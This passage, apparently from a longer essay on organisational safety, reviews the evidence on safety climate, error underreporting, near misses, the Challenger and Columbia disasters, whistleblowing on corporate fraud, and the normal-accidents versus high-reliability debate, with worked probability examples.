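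Three meta-analyses have combined many such studies: Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, and Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*. To make their results easier to picture, suppose that climate and injuries both follow bell curves. The chance that a group with a better climate than the median also has fewer injuries than the median is then

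$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the (negative) correlation. A coin flip would be right half the time.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Correlation | Chance of fewer injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals, 27 samples | −0.14 | 54% |
| Christian and colleagues | Work groups, 13 samples | −0.39 | 63% |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups, past injuries and later climate | −0.29 | 59% |
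| Beus and colleagues | Groups, climate and later injuries | −0.24 | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals, 47 samples | −0.14 | 54% |

Safety climate predicts injuries, but only weakly. The link is stronger for groups, probably because averaging many people's answers removes some of their personal quirks.

It also matters whether the attitudes or the injuries came first. A worker who saw a colleague lose a finger last spring will probably rate the company's safety lower this autumn, so attitudes and injuries would be correlated even if attitudes prevented nothing. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, but the gap is too small to show that one effect is stronger. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, though only six of its studies measured climate first. Among individuals,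 Jiang and colleagues found that the correlation between climate and injuries was about 0.13 closer to zero when the survey came before the injuries, which would leave very little of it.

Some preventive effect still seems likely. The belief that managers care about safety predicted fewer later injuries (a correlation of −0.30), and did so more consistently than safety climate as a whole.

Nearly all this research concerns injuries such as falls, cuts and burns, which are frequent enough to count and happen to the people who fill in the surveys, whereas hidden failures mostly hurt other people. Nobody could have learned about MCAS by comparing a survey of Boeing's factory workers with a log of their injuries. The follow-up periods are also too short. Studies that measured later injuries in groups followed them for an average of nine and a half months, and the correlation weakened over longer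 periods.

Even on building sites, minor injuries are a poor guide to deaths. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, note that ordinary injury rates count a cut hand and a death as one incident each. Over decades, minor injuries in construction have fallen much more than deaths. Across 31 utility and construction organisations, they found that serious injuries and deaths were rarer over long periods where more of the most dangerous hazards had a direct safeguard, such as a barrier that still works when somebody makes a mistake. Inspectors can check for such barriers without asking people about their attitudes.

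The evidence for outside inspection is somewhat better. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pooled 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. The results varied enormously, and the two newest studies alone showed a reduction of only 11 percent. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a cleaner test, using workplaces that California had chosen for inspection at random. Injuries there fell by about 9 percent compared with similar uninspected workplaces. Random selection makes it much harder to argue that the inspected firms were already improving for other reasons.

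### When a low error count means silence

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected hospital units with better leaders to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Her 1996 study found that they had more recorded errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her method. Investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units, through daily visits, patients' charts and confidential reports. Staff separately answered questions about their managers and colleagues. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and tended to be higher in units where nurses rated their manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74).

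Edmondson suspected that nurses with good managers were more willing to report errors. An unrecorded error doesn't show up in the count, so

$$\text{recorded errors} = \text{actual errors} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Suppose a unit where staff are afraid to report errors makes 30 and records 8 percent of them, while a unit where staff report openly makes 26 and records 90 percent. The first unit would record 2.4 errors and the second 23.4, almost the same range that Edmondson found, although the second unit is slightly safer.

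Two pieces of evidence support her explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports but 0.31 for those that investigators also found in charts, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

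Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so her data don't show that open units are safer. But they show that a manager who rewards low error counts may be rewarding silence. This is one reason NASA's reporting scheme for pilots is confidential. Underreporting also affects the research on safety climate. An audit cited by both Beus and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues suggested that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported.

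Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that willingness to question a mistake varies between wards of the same hospital and is a trait of small groups, typically of four to 20 people. A company's average survey score could therefore be good even if the one team that knows about a fault is afraid to mention it.

Estimating how much harm goes unrecorded requires looking for it independently and then checking the official reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this for hospitals. According to its later account, it found in 2012 that hospitals had failed to capture 86 percent of the harm to patients. Its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, put the figure at 49 percent. The 2025 report counted harm as captured if any of a hospital's surveillance systems caught it, so a broader definition may explain part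 of the improvement.

Fear is only one reason for the gap. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. A nurse who regards a bad reaction as a normal risk of treatment sees no reason to report it. Protecting people who report would do little to uncover these cases, which somebody has to find by searching the records. Hospitals can also fail to report harm they have recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had passed on only 5 of 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report.

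### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

A near miss can warn people of a failure before it does serious harm, but they have to recognise it as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008, some of which included NASA staff and contractors. Participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission had gone well, and others that the flaw had destroyed it. A third group read that the flaw had caused a problem but the spacecraft had survived because the sun happened to be in the right place.

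The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the one who had lost the spacecraft.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms were more likely to drive on and felt the risk was lower.

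Some reassurance after a safe trip is reasonable when nobody knows the odds. It just isn't worth much. If a storm wrecks a rover four times in ten, the chance of surviving three storms in a row is

$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22$$

so more than one driver in five would have a perfect record after three very dangerous trips.

How a near miss is described also affects what people learn from it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after learning that a house had escaped earlier storms undamaged. The effect reversed when the account also made clear how close the storm had come to causing harm. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after those in which the danger was less clear.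 Aviation probably has the best reporting system of any industry, so even a good reporting scheme can collect odd events without organisations learning from the ones that look harmless.

### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage the O-rings.

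The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eaten into one. Their tests showed that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it. They judged the damage an acceptable risk, and then treated similar damage on later flights as normal. When worse damage appeared in 1985, they analysed it and widened the acceptable range again.

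Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found little evidence of managers knowingly breaking rules to save the schedule. Engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, wrote down the problem and discussed it at formal reviews. This makes the case harder for optimists about safety culture to dismiss, because the shuttle programme had many of the habits that define one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to NASA's reasoning. Gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three. But the design called for no burning at all, so Feynman regarded the damage as a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

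On the evening before the launch, with temperatures near freezing forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers knew of damage on both a cold flight and a warm one, which seemed to show no pattern. Nobody compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. Among the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damage in this type of joint. All four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below were among them, against three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was

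$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}} = \frac{35}{8{,}855} \approx 0.004$$

or about 1 in 250. The 17-degree dividing line comes from hindsight, so the real evidence was a little weaker than that. It was still strong enough to justify waiting a day.

In 2003 NASA lost another crew of seven when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that the agency had repeated the pattern.

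### Who exposes corporate fraud

Reporting systems are of little use when managers want to keep a fault quiet, as the chairman of AXA Rosenberg did. The best counts of what happens then come from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and published the results in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among the frauds that somebody other than the company's own leadership exposed, the shares were:

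| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Analysts, short sellers and others exposed the rest. Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes policing company accounts, together exposed no more frauds than employees did. The shares don't show how often a given employee speaks up, though, because hundreds of people may have known about a fraud that one of them finally reported.

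They also leave out frauds that nobody exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many there were by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors and faced intense suspicion, so their frauds were much more likely to come to light. By comparing these clients with other companies, the economists estimated that only about one corporate fraud in three is normally detected. The true share is lower if some of the Andersen clients' frauds stayed hidden even then.

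Speaking up can damage an employee's career. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. This figure may exaggerate the typical risk, because people who suffer retaliation have more reason to go public. But the public cases are the ones a worried colleague will have read about.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30 percent of what it recovers. This law matters most in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

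Internal reports are also useful. In a 2020 study of records from companies' internal hotlines, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a high number of reports was not a bad sign.

Most whistleblower rewards are for exposing fraud, but a few cover dangerous products. In 2021 the American road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai had dismissed him. In cases like his, as at Boeing, someone inside the company already knew about the latent defect. Rewards could not have exposed Heartbleed sooner in the same way, because no employee was keeping the bug secret.

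### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to intervene.

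Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the light didn't show whether it had closed. Other instruments suggested there was too much water in the system, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. The trained crew could have managed any one of these small faults, but the combination misled them.

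Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible, since a system with 100 parts has 161,700 groups of three. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought this too pessimistic. From the mid-1980s they studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and American aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The group called these high-reliability organisations. They trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and let whoever knew most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the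 crew searched, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

The Berkeley group chose organisations that were already reliable, which introduces the opposite bias to a list of disasters. Without a comparison group, they couldn't show that less reliable organisations lacked the same habits. Later hospital studies compared units and found fewer reported medication errors where nurses had these habits. But fewer reports could mean either fewer errors or less willingness to report them, as Edmondson found.

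Perrow's theory has a different weakness. It doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so its defenders can respond to any good safety record by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. Perrow also accepted that most disasters, including Chernobyl and Challenger, were not normal accidents in his sense, and blamed them on more ordinary management failures.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had the discipline and backup systems that the Berkeley group admired, and no weapon had exploded by accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota raised the alarm after seeing a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots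 ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, though defenders of high reliability can reply that the aircraft were stopped.

In 2001, Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries and found more accidental releases at the more complex ones, which gives Perrow some statistical support. Complex refineries also have more equipment that can leak, so this doesn't prove that unexpected interactions caused the additional releases.

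Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson argued in 2004 that the two sides were partly talking about different systems. A carrier crew can usually slow down or send aircraft elsewhere, so its work is less tightly coupled than it looks. The crew also repeats the same well-understood tasks every day. They added that a reliable part isn't necessarily safe, since an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX, for example, was working as designed when it responded to a false reading.

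The evidence for high reliability is therefore strongest for mistakes that a crew can see and correct during familiar work. Good crews may also survive a latent defect when it first appears, as the Lion Air crew did on the night before the crash, but they also need to report enough for somebody to find the cause.

Perrow's evidence mainly concerns emergent failures. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a particularly clear example. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in good visibility, killing 26 people. The crew of a radar aircraft in the area was supposed to keep track of both the jets and the helicopters. Over three years, each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work. Those adaptations caused no trouble until the units had to rely on one another.

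Neither side has much evidence about delayed harm. A carrier crew knows within seconds whether an aircraft has landed safely, and the accident at Three Mile Island unfolded over hours. Doctors who prescribed thalidomide could have been as alert as a carrier crew and still seen nothing wrong for months.
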